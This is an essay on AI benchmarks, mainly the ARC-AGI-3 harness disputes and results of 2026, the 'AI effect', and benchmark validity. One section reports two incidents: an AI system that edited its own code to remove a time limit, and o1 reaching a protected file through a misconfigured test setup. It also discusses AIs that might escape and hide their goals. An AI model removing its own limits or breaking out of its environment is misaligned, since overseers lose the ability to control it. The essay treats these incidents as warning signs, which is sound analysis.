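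Meanwhile, the organizers had studied why models failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how they wrote down a winning strategy for each public game, then had AI coding tools compare it with the two models' recorded reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that they traced the models' scores of under 1 percent to three recurring errors across 160 games. After reading the analysis, OpenAI suspected that the testing software caused part of the problem.

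### What a model may remember between moves

A harness is the software around a model during a test. In ARC-AGI-3, it passes the model each new frame of the game and carries out the move the model chooses. It also controls what the model can still see of its earlier moves and reasoning.

ARC Prize originally gave every model the same minimal harness, with a short prompt and no tools, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not that of the people who wrote the software. An experiment before the launch supported this policy. Researchers at Duke University had developed a harness using three of the public games, and ARC Prize tried it on the rest. On a variant of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent, which shows that the model could read the grids and send moves well enough to win. On another, the model scored 0 with or without it, so a harness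 that works well on some games may do nothing on others.

On July 29, OpenAI published an objection to how the official harness handled memory. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each move, and the harness deleted that reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began to delete the oldest part of the record.

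OpenAI changed two settings. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and "compaction" summarizes a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. With both, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that tests should use these settings because it trains its models with them and uses them in its products.

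The organizers replied that they used one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Using identical software makes models easier to compare, but it can put a model at a disadvantage if it was built to work in another way.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the organizers tested it both ways. Their Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning, which the organizers cannot read, and uses compaction for long games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games, with the cost of each run:

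| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With the Standard harness, the model did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because it then wrote more of its reasoning in the visible notes, which the harness kept. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected how well the model did. Runs with more reasoning were often cheaper, probably because the model solved the games in fewer moves.

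OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many news outlets compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admitted that TNW had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent.

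TNW's headline goes too far, though. The Provider Adapter preserves what the model has worked out, but it contains no strategies for the games. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help in OpenAI's own experiment and reached only 38.3 percent, even though the games were easier. Most of the difference between that score and Astra's must come from the model.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same simple conditions, including how well they decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. The organizers still believe that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. For a comparison with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, because the human testers did not forget their plans after every move. But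 the testers had no notepad, while a model always has a written record.

### Fewer moves than people

Before the launch, the organizers expected AI to keep needing more moves than people, because even a model that could complete a game might need far more exploration. But with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average.

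ARC Prize concluded that its expectation still holds for brute-force methods but not for leading models. Once such a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people or better. Astra's notes give some idea of how. It invented a shorthand for the state of each game, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for shortening the color-10 mechanism to a length of two. When the organizers also let Astra run code, it wrote a program to solve the maze in tu93, then added others for combat and predicting the patrols.

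The comparison with people has some limits. Testers earned their bonus for completing a game, not for using few moves, so some probably made more moves than they needed to. The score also excludes the time and money that a model's moves take. At maximum effort, Astra's run cost about $315 per game, while people cost ARC Prize about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses.

The number of moves also captures only part of Chollet's definition of intelligence, which divides skill by priors as well as experience. The count measures experience within a game and leaves out what a model learned in training, which for Astra was an enormous amount. But the models of March 2026 had also trained on huge amounts of data and scored under 1 percent, so training data alone did not make the games easy.

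### The results in December 2026

The next table combines the organizers' published results with the Standard scores Faisal reports. Commercial models played the semi-private games, and contest entries ran their own software offline on the private sets.

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter or own software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC (contest winner) | 2025 | 24.0% | – | – |
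| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Yi-Chia Chen (contest winner) | December 2026 | 91.25% | – | – |
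| Tufa Labs (contest winner) | December 2026 | – | – | 72.6% |

The choice of harness changes which model comes first. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the Provider Adapter, but Claude Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of it with the Standard harness. No model has matched the human baseline with the Standard harness, so ARC-AGI-3 is still unsolved under the organizers' stricter conditions.

Contest entrants also made fast progress on the games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent, and Chen came second. Frieder's entry reached 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard. Its agents write down which rules they have confirmed and which guesses they have ruled out, and save useful scripts for later. Unlike the winners of the 2024 and 2025 puzzle contests, which used test-time training, the system never trains on the games it is playing. Alexis Fox, whose team had built the Duke harness, and co-authors won the best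 paper prize for a method that gives a model a complete history of the game and lets it search that history with code. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

The older puzzles no longer distinguish between the best models. Ten entries in ARC Prize's table since June 2026 have the same score on ARC-AGI-1, 98.5 percent. Smaller and cheaper models differ much more, especially on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. A model can therefore do well on the puzzles and poorly on the games, even though both rely on core knowledge and unfamiliar rules.

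### ARC-AGI-4

The organizers had said from the start that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. In September they called Astra's results a major milestone but did not consider the model AGI, because the games are far simpler than the real world. Each game follows fixed rules and has a definite goal, even if the player has to discover it.

The organizers plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what they call the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones. The organizers think AI systems showed in 2026 that they can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. They gave the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example, and thought it drew on the same goal-setting, planning, memory and exploration as the games.

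Such a test will be harder to score than its predecessors, because an invention has neither the single correct answer of a grid puzzle nor the last level of a game. Judges may disagree about whether an idea is new or just an unfamiliar combination of old ones.

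## Why are observers often underwhelmed when a test is passed?

After a machine passes a famous test, many people decide that the task never needed intelligence. This is called the AI effect. It has at least six possible causes, and some of them are good reasons for doubt, though people who complain about the effect often suspect the doubters of changing the standard after the test was passed.

An observer may be unimpressed by what the machine did, or may be impressed but still not believe that the machine is generally intelligent.

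### The sayings behind the term

Larry Tesler, a computer scientist known for his work on user interfaces, said around 1970 that "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Most people know the version that Hofstadter printed in 1979, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler corrected the quotation in *CV*, a page on his website, and wrote that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

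Also in 1979, the writer Pamela McCorduck described "a chorus of critics" who said "that's not thinking" each time a computer did something new, such as play good checkers. *Quote* (O'Toole, 2024), a chronology of such sayings, includes her remark and many anonymous jokes from the 1980s.

The best-known version is John McCarthy's: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more." In the 2011 obituary *John McCarthy*, Meyer recalled hearing him say it. O'Toole found no earlier record of the remark, but people were saying "If it works, it isn't AI" by 1984, so McCarthy may have been repeating a common joke.

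McCarthy's complaint is about the label "AI", while Tesler's and McCorduck's are about intelligence itself. Meyer's example is garbage collection, the automatic recovery of computer memory that a program no longer needs. It was once advanced AI and is now an ordinary algorithm. O'Toole's is software for algebra and calculus, which moved from AI to the study of algorithms once it worked well. If people reclassify AI's solved problems under other fields, AI will always seem to have solved very little, whatever they think about intelligence.

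McCarthy himself was disappointed with Deep Blue, which had won by computing power and not by understanding chess as experts do. Vardi, in *Artificial Intelligence*, mentions this disappointment and McCarthy's complaint in the same short article. McCarthy evidently thought that people gave AI too little credit in general but too much for this victory.

### Six possible causes

Sometimes the test was weaker than people had claimed. If this is the main cause, the winning machine should be of little use for anything else, and observers should be more impressed by machines that can do many things. The quiz program Watson fits the first prediction. When it won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the philosopher John Searle said, according to Vardi, that IBM had invented "an ingenious program, not a computer that can think". IBM then lost billions trying to build a health-care business on that success, according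 to a history of AI in Communications of the ACM. The losses suggest that winning a quiz is weak evidence of ability at other work, though they don't settle whether Watson could think.

A feat may also look less intelligent once people know how the machine does it. O'Toole dates the joke "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" to 1982. If this explanation is right, people who know the method should give less credit for the same performance. But Simon knew how Deep Blue worked and still called what it did thinking.

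The experimental evidence for this second cause is thin. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people news stories that described chatbots in either human or computational terms, and the wording had no effect on the mental abilities they attributed to the chatbots. In *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions*, short videos that presented the models as companions raised the mental capacities that viewers attributed to them. A friendly description may therefore raise people's estimate of a chatbot's mental abilities, but it is less clear that a mechanical one lowers it. Neither experiment tested the explanation directly, because neither taught people how a program solves a particular problem.

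Tesler's explanation was that people protect whatever seems to make humans special. If he was right, people should downgrade a skill because a machine has it, however well the machine performs, and those whose self-respect depends most on that skill should object the most. McCorduck later wrote that a generation of Western intellectuals had taken "their identity mainly from their intelligence" and were now too old to ask with any conviction whether machines think. On her account, the AI effect should fade as younger people replace them.

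Other observers may be underwhelmed because they expected a machine with a whole mind and got one with a single skill. The good chess players they knew of were human, and also talked, got bored and had friends. Hofstadter's imaginary chess program, which would rather discuss poetry, also had these human traits. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues argue in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* that people often conflate human intelligence with other aspects of human psychology. If this explains the disappointment, a machine that could do every intellectual task would still disappoint people as long as it seemed to have no feelings or personality, whereas if the only problem is that tests are too narrow, such a machine should satisfy them.

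A pass can also come so slowly and ambiguously that no single moment is surprising. A few judges took a chatbot for a person in 2014, and by the time GPT-4.5 clearly passed the Turing test in 2025, hundreds of millions of people had talked with language models. The pass got some headlines, but a Scientific American article said it "barely made the news". The same article reports a friend's suggestion that most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman, if they had seen it all at once. Nobody can test that directly, but if the explanation is right, a sudden jump on a respected test should cause more excitement than an equal gain spread over several years.

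Finally, people who use a model every day see it fail. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model handles 98 percent of requests correctly and someone makes 50 requests a day. That person sees one mistake a day on average, and only about 36 percent of days pass without one. A score of 98 percent would be superb on most exams, but it may not seem so to someone who has just seen the model make a mistake. Heavy users are therefore likely to be less impressed by a high score than people who only read about it, at least until mistakes become very rare.

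### What psychologists have measured

Most of the relevant experiments are about the wish to protect human distinctiveness. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists at Stanford University, became interested in this when AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) quotes Santoro recalling that people "often seemed defensive" and kept turning the conversation to what AI could not yet do.

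Santoro and Monin published five studies with 5,111 participants in 2023. They began with 20 human attributes. Ten seemed to be shared by AI, such as using logic, using language, remembering things and recognizing faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humor, holding beliefs, being moral and feeling love. When 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were on each attribute, they rated humans higher on all 20, even on "doing computations". The gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

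In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes. With about 400 people in each group, an experiment like this can usually detect a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation, so a reliable difference may still be small.

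Further experiments tested other explanations, such as that participants were saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce the effect.

Santoro and Monin named their finding "the AI Effect", but it differs somewhat from what Tesler and McCorduck described. Participants rated what is essential to being *human*, not what counts as *intelligence*. Someone can read about AI, decide that love matters more to being human than they had thought, and still believe that playing chess takes intelligence.

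The ratings of the shared attributes test Tesler's idea more directly, and they went against it. Santoro and Monin expected people who read about AI to rate logic and language as less essential, but those people didn't. In their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they write that they collected the data in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They wondered whether people who now use such tools routinely would still feel threatened.

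The first experiment in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) divided 240 people into three groups. One group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency (the ability to think and act), another read that robots were still in their infancy, and the third read nothing. All three groups then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, from 1 ("more essential for robots") to 7 ("more essential for humans").

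| What participants read | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Robots have high agency | 4.65 |
| Nothing | 5.01 |
| Robots have low agency | 5.20 |

The first group's average was 0.46 standard deviations below that of the group that read nothing and 0.59 below that of the group that read about primitive robots, both moderate effects. The same drop appeared in a second experiment with 350 people. In that experiment, people who read about capable robots also agreed more strongly that the differences between humans and machines were becoming "flimsy", and this accounted for part of the drop.

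The result is weaker evidence for Tesler than it looks, because the scale has robots at one end. Someone who has just read that robots plan very well may conclude that planning is essential for robots too, and choose a rating closer to the middle without thinking any less of human planning. All three averages were above the midpoint of 4, so every group still considered these abilities more essential for humans. In the second experiment, the ratings of feelings and personality did not change, although Santoro and Monin had found that ratings of such attributes rose. The difference in wording may explain why the two teams got nearly opposite results.

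Some findings fit poorly with the idea that people mainly defend human uniqueness. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), people rated themselves before and after seeing answers from a language model. Afterwards they rated their own abilities to think, act and feel more highly, but considered these abilities less uniquely human. Kim and McGill, in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that people saw machines with social and emotional skills as having a humanlike mind, and that this then affected how they saw humans.

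The best evidence that people rate the same performance lower when a machine produces it comes from creative writing. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that people rated writing lower when they learned that AI had produced some or all of it, and that this bias was hard to reduce. But many readers want a story to come from someone's experience and may reasonably like it less if it doesn't, a reason that doesn't apply to grid puzzles.

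Researchers could test the AI effect directly by asking people which tasks require intelligence, telling half of them that a machine has since done one of those tasks, and asking everyone again. If the effect is as strong as the sayings suggest, the people who were told should be much more likely than the others to stop saying that the task requires intelligence, even when both groups read the same description of it.

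### When nothing seems alarming

In 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander drew a more worrying conclusion from the pattern. His Astral Codex Ten post *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* begins with two incidents that would once have sounded frightening. The Japanese startup Sakana had built an "AI scientist" that wrote computer science papers. When the system ran out of time, it edited its own code to remove the time limit. OpenAI's o1, code-named Strawberry, had to hack into a protected file during a safety test. The testers had accidentally made the file inaccessible, but o1 got it anyway through a badly configured part of their computer system.

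Both incidents look dull when examined closely. Sakana's system included a coding tool that gives a language model error messages to fix, and removing the time limit is an obvious fix for a timeout. OpenAI had told o1 to hack, and breaking out was easy. OpenAI called the behavior benign, but also said the incident showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as resources, because these help with almost any goal.

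Alexander saw the same thing in the history of intelligence tests, where milestones had been passed "in the most ambiguous way possible". Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry found new proofs, but only for certain problems that few people cared about. Its AlphaFold predicted how proteins fold, but this seemed "just mechanical". Some users had formed romantic attachments to chatbots, but people attributed this to the users rather than the chatbots.

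He offered three explanations:

- Imitating intelligence without having it is easier than people expected.
- Human egos are so fragile that people will never credit a machine with intelligence.
- "Intelligence" is a meaningless concept, because it always consists of parts that don't seem intelligent, such as search, statistics and pattern matching.

Alexander accepted all three. He wrote that a single advance tends to look like a mere trick, while the whole series looks more like people unfairly raising the standard. On reflection, he leaned towards the idea that intelligence is made of unintelligent parts.

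If he is right about that, "it's only search" is a poor objection, because a full account of the human brain would presumably describe only cells exchanging signals. But mechanisms still differ in what they can do. A table of stored answers and a system that learns new tasks are both made of simple parts, but only the learning system can handle something new. So it is still fair to ask how a machine passed a test, if the aim is to find out what else the machine could do.

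Alexander worried that the same process would remove every warning sign. He imagined a future in which everyone knows that AIs sometimes try to escape from their computers and hide their goals, but people treat this as one more software problem, like Excel turning things into dates. In his words, "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He admitted that he couldn't call this attitude wrong, since nobody should panic every time a model makes up a journal reference, but said the attitude made it hard "to draw a red line".

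The later record is mixed. Alexander expected language models to pass the Turing test within a year or two, if they had not already, without anyone caring, and he was largely right. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 caused a great stir. It was sudden and a computer could check it, so the reaction suggests that the ambiguity of earlier milestones contributed a lot to the indifference. Sutherland, who had once been wary of such an AI, welcomed the proof, which fits Alexander's worry, but Yudkowsky was still alarmed.

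A dull explanation also matters less for a warning sign than for an intelligence test. If a chess program wins by brute force, there is good reason to doubt that it can do anything else, but a program that removes a safety limit because of a quirk in its error handling has still removed the limit. A rule that testers must stop whenever a model leaves its test environment would work even if no one was impressed by the escape.

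### Revising a standard or evading it

A new standard can also come from honest learning. *Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay, compares some passed tests to false summits, which look like the top of a mountain until a climber reaches them. Its first example is a student who had made close friends online, entirely through text. After thinking about AI companions, the student realized that it would have hurt if one of these friends had come to town without getting in touch. The possibility of meeting had been part of the friendship all along, but it became obvious only when the student considered a companion that could never visit.

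The essay uses the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's distinction between degenerating and progressive changes to a theory to tell false summits from moved goalposts. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth kept adding small extra circles to the planets' paths. Lakatos's term for this is degenerating, because the circles explained past observations but predicted nothing new. When Uranus later strayed from its expected orbit, other astronomers made a progressive change by proposing an unseen planet and calculating where it should be. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune.

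This suggests two questions to ask about any new standard for AI:

1. Did its supporters state it before the result that it is supposed to explain away?
2. Does it rest on a failure that anyone can check?

*Summits and Goalposts* presents the ARC-AGI series as a model of honest revision, and the record largely supports this. Each new version came with a stated theory of what models lacked, and the leading models then failed it. But these initial failures support the theories less strongly than the discovery of Neptune supported Newton's theory of gravity, because the organizers designed each version around the weaknesses of existing systems. A better sign of honesty is their prediction that AI would keep needing more moves than people in the ARC-AGI-3 games, because it could have turned out wrong. For the leading models it did, and the organizers acknowledged this.

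After the 1996 match, Davis listed questions that Deep Blue could not answer, and anyone could confirm that the machine had no way to answer them. Hofstadter revised his position the same year, dropping chess and keeping music. Machines had not yet produced much good music, but no experiment could find the soul that he thought music required.

Searle had argued since 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding, so his remark about Watson did not set a new standard. But his view also meant that no test score could have changed his mind, which makes his standard useless for judging progress.

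Whether observers have changed their minds about a test has to be checked person by person. Suppose 30 of 100 commentators say that a chess champion would have to be intelligent, and the other 70 disagree or say nothing. Once a machine wins, the 30 go quiet and the 70 explain that chess was never a good test. Different people are now speaking, though it can look as if the whole group changed its mind. Dreyfus and Chomsky, for instance, never accepted chess as a test of thinking, so their indifference in 1997 can't count as an evasion. To show clearly that someone moved the goalposts, a critic needs an earlier statement by the same person, and few such complaints include one.

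### o3 and GPT-6 Astra

Many observers were impressed when OpenAI's models passed ARC-AGI tests, so these two cases are a useful check on the explanations. Chollet and the other organizers, who knew the tests best, praised o3 in December 2024 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but did not consider either model AGI.

The speed of the gains probably explains much of the excitement. The best score on the semi-private puzzles rose by more than 30 points within weeks, and the best official score on the games more than tripled in about two months, though with a more helpful harness. Both gains fit the prediction that people react strongly to sudden jumps. Astra's pass was also more ambiguous because the model scored much lower with the Standard harness, and much of the argument was about which score to believe.

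Wounded pride explains the objections less well. Marcus complained that o3 had trained on published puzzles, Mitchell that it used too much computation, and TNW that Astra's score depended on its harness. All three objected to how the systems had earned their scores. Pride may have made some critics look harder for such problems, but others could check most of the facts behind the objections.

The refusals to call either model AGI also meet the first criterion for honest revision, at least partly, because ARC Prize had said before each pass that passing would not be enough to show AGI. But its 2024 publicity had also made much bolder claims about the puzzles, so readers had some reason to expect more.

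OpenAI had not revealed how o3 worked, so knowing the mechanism made little difference to the first reactions. Even so, Chollet's guess at the method reminded Willison of a chess computer. If a guess can have this effect, people may be able to find a dull description for almost any system. For example, "it just predicts the next word" describes how developers first train a language model, but explains very little about how the trained model solves a puzzle.

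The idea that people are disappointed when a system has one skill rather than general intelligence fits Deep Blue much better than Astra. Astra is a general-purpose model, and the organizers withheld the title of AGI because the games are much simpler than the real world. All of this evidence comes from researchers, journalists and people with something at stake. ARC Prize needs unsolved tests to stay relevant, and OpenAI needs its models to look impressive. Ordinary users may have reacted quite differently.

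### Crediting machines with too much

People can also make the opposite mistake. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's text for keywords and responded with a stock question or a rearranged version of the user's own words. If someone mentioned their mother, for instance, it might ask about their parents without any understanding of what a parent is.

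Users nevertheless confided in ELIZA as if it were a person. Weizenbaum knew that people become attached to musical instruments, motorcycles and cars, but he was surprised that very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". SKMurphy's *Quotes for Entrepreneurs Curated in July 2026* (2026) reprints the passage. The tendency to see understanding or feeling in a program that has neither is now called the ELIZA effect.

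Users still credit language models with emotions and consciousness, often against the opinion of experts, according to *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025). The paper treats this as separate from crediting a model with intelligence, such as the ability to reason or plan. Someone could therefore dismiss a model's exam results and still feel cared for by the model.

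How much credit people give AI depends heavily on the question they are asked. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities and, on average, placed AI systems between inanimate objects and ants in agency. They rated ChatGPT about as capable as a rock of feeling pleasure and pain. But Stone's 529 participants rated ChatGPT's thinking above that of infants and animals and below that of adults. The first study asked about abilities such as planning and acting, which people may not associate with a program that only responds to questions.

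People seem to give machines much more credit for conversation than for difficult work. ELIZA did almost nothing, but it asked people about themselves, and they told it their troubles. AlphaFold solved a problem that biologists had worked on for decades, but its output is a list of positions for the atoms in a protein, and hardly anyone suspected it had a mind.

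## What does a pass show, and how should progress be measured?

People's reactions to a passed test depend partly on pride, surprise and habit, so they are a poor guide to what the pass shows. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A test's construct validity can depend on who takes it. An English vocabulary test measures verbal ability fairly well among people who grew up speaking English, but among recent immigrants it mostly measures how long they have lived in the country. Similarly, skill at chess may indicate something about a person's other abilities, but it indicated almost nothing about what else Deep Blue could do.

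*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most articles defined the quality they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only about 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, a reader can't tell whether a small lead is luck. If two equally good models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly on average, their scores on a 100-question benchmark will differ by five points or more about 40 percent of the time. The reviewers warned that weak links between tasks and claims can misdirect research and policy, and they published a checklist for benchmark authors.

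Researchers can also check a test by comparing it with others. Its scores should agree with those on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and should not simply follow something unrelated (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. ARC-AGI-1 had a problem with discriminant validity, because older models' scores depended heavily on grid size. ARC-AGI-2 may have a problem with convergent validity. Inkling 2 Small did well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but very poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 games, although both are meant to test how well a system handles unfamiliar rules.

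### How a pass can mislead

Engineers can build a machine for one task, as IBM did for chess. The programs that together solved 81 percent of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles were also useless for anything else. The obvious way to check for this is to give the same system a different kind of task.

A general-purpose model's score can also mislead if its developers aim their training at the test, just as drilling pupils on past exam papers raises their grades more than their understanding. Researchers can find out how much of the score comes from such drilling by measuring the same ability with a new test that the developers did not know about.

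Contamination requires a different check, which compares a model's results on old questions with its results on questions written after its training ended. Contamination can have little effect on scores. GPT-3 had seen many of the Winograd schemas in training, but it did almost as well on those it hadn't seen.

A narrow format can also inflate a score, because a system may rely on a feature all the questions share. Researchers can test for this by changing the format while keeping the problems the same, as Mitchell's group did when it changed the digits in ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5.2 kept most of its score after that change, so a critic who finds one of these flaws still has to show how many points it accounts for.

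### What a pass does to the odds

All these flaws make a system without general intelligence more likely to pass, so a pass is weaker evidence of general intelligence. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 systems are generally intelligent, so that a system picked at random has a 10 percent chance of being generally intelligent. If generally intelligent systems pass the test 95 percent of the time, 95 of those 100 pass.

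If 5 percent of the 900 systems that are not general pass, that is 45 systems, so 95 of the 140 that pass are general. If half of the 900 pass, that is 450 systems, so only 95 of the 545 that pass are general. Five general systems fail in either case, along with 855 of the others in the first case and 450 in the second.

| Chance that a non-general system passes | Probability of generality after a pass | Probability of generality after a failure |
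|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 17% | 1.1% |

In the bottom row, a pass has lost most of its value as evidence, but a failure is still strong evidence. Engineers can build any number of narrow systems that pass without changing how often a general system would fail. This is why the claim that a general system must pass a benchmark holds up better than the claim that any system that passes is general.

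This advantage disappears if general systems often fail. If they pass only 60 percent of the time, a failure lowers the probability from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent in the first case and 8 percent in the second. This is a concern for ARC-AGI-1 because most of the online workers who tried it would probably have missed the 85 percent target. The testing software can also cause a failure. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored very differently with two harnesses.

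Passing several tests can be better evidence of generality than passing one. If a non-general system has a 50 percent chance of passing each of three tests, and its results are independent, passing all three raises the probability of generality from 10 to 43 percent. Passing three sets of grid puzzles would raise it much less, because a trick that works on one set probably works on the others.

### Looking for tasks that are still easy for people

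ARC Prize says its ARC-AGI series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The organizers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, then look for new ones after AI catches up. The evidence for general intelligence is how hard it becomes to find such tasks, so no single pass has to prove it.

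By this measure, progress has been very fast. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3 passed the 85 percent mark. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 percent, according to Vahdati and colleagues. ARC-AGI-3 lasted six months, if we accept the score achieved with the more helpful harness. But developers paid little attention to ARC-AGI-1 in its early years, so the shorter lifetimes partly reflect the greater effort they put into the later versions.

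Vahdati and colleagues found that every type of system scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and concluded that AI was fundamentally limited in combining rules. The gap had almost disappeared for the best models by November 2026. The organizers had chosen ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that existing methods could not solve, which partly explains the large initial drop.

The result also depends on which people AI is compared with. Vahdati and colleagues report that the average tester scored 60 percent on ARC-AGI-2, so AI overtook the average person well before it came close to a perfect score. If the organizers one day fail to find new tasks that people can do and AI can't, they may just have run out of ideas. Their tests also have to be cheap to run on a computer, which excludes tasks such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

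### Combining many benchmarks

A scale built from many benchmarks can continue after some of them saturate, as long as researchers keep adding harder ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, a statistical method that is common in educational testing. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and estimates them together so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty))),

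where *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and *s* is 0.22. A model with an ability of 140 is expected to score 50 percent, one with 150 scores 90 percent, and one with 160 scores about 99 percent. The last two models are hard to tell apart on this benchmark. On one with a difficulty of 160, they would score 10 and 50 percent. Models don't all need to take the same tests, because, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the method can estimate a model's ability from any subset of them.

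Epoch AI reports that after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the highest ECI score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for other models. Its more recent estimate for the leading models is 16.6 points a year, which Ivanov uses as a comparison in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI tested whether straight lines or accelerating curves better predicted data it had held back. Three of its four measures of progress showed strong evidence of acceleration.

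Epoch AI thinks reasoning models caused the acceleration, but the timing is uncertain. Another of its analyses puts the change in April 2024, five months before the first of these models came out. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that the combined trend hides what happened at each company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company took the lead after speeding up, so the industry can seem to have sped up twice although each company did so only once. On this view, Anthropic's progress may have sped up because it started large-scale training for reasoning late.

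An ECI point has no meaning outside the scale. A gain from 130 to 140 equals one from 150 to 160 only because of how the formula defines the scale, and the two gains may not be equally useful. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. If most of them have answers that a computer can check, it mainly measures ability at such tasks, which are also the easiest to train for.

Scores at the top of the scale can also be uncertain. Epoch AI estimated Gemini 3 Pro's score at 154 in November 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 14 points a year, that interval spans about half a year of progress.

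### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's ability as a length of time. It records how long skilled people take to complete a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model that succeeds on half the tasks that take people five hours has a horizon of about five hours. This does not mean that it can replace a person for five hours, because it fails the other half of those tasks.

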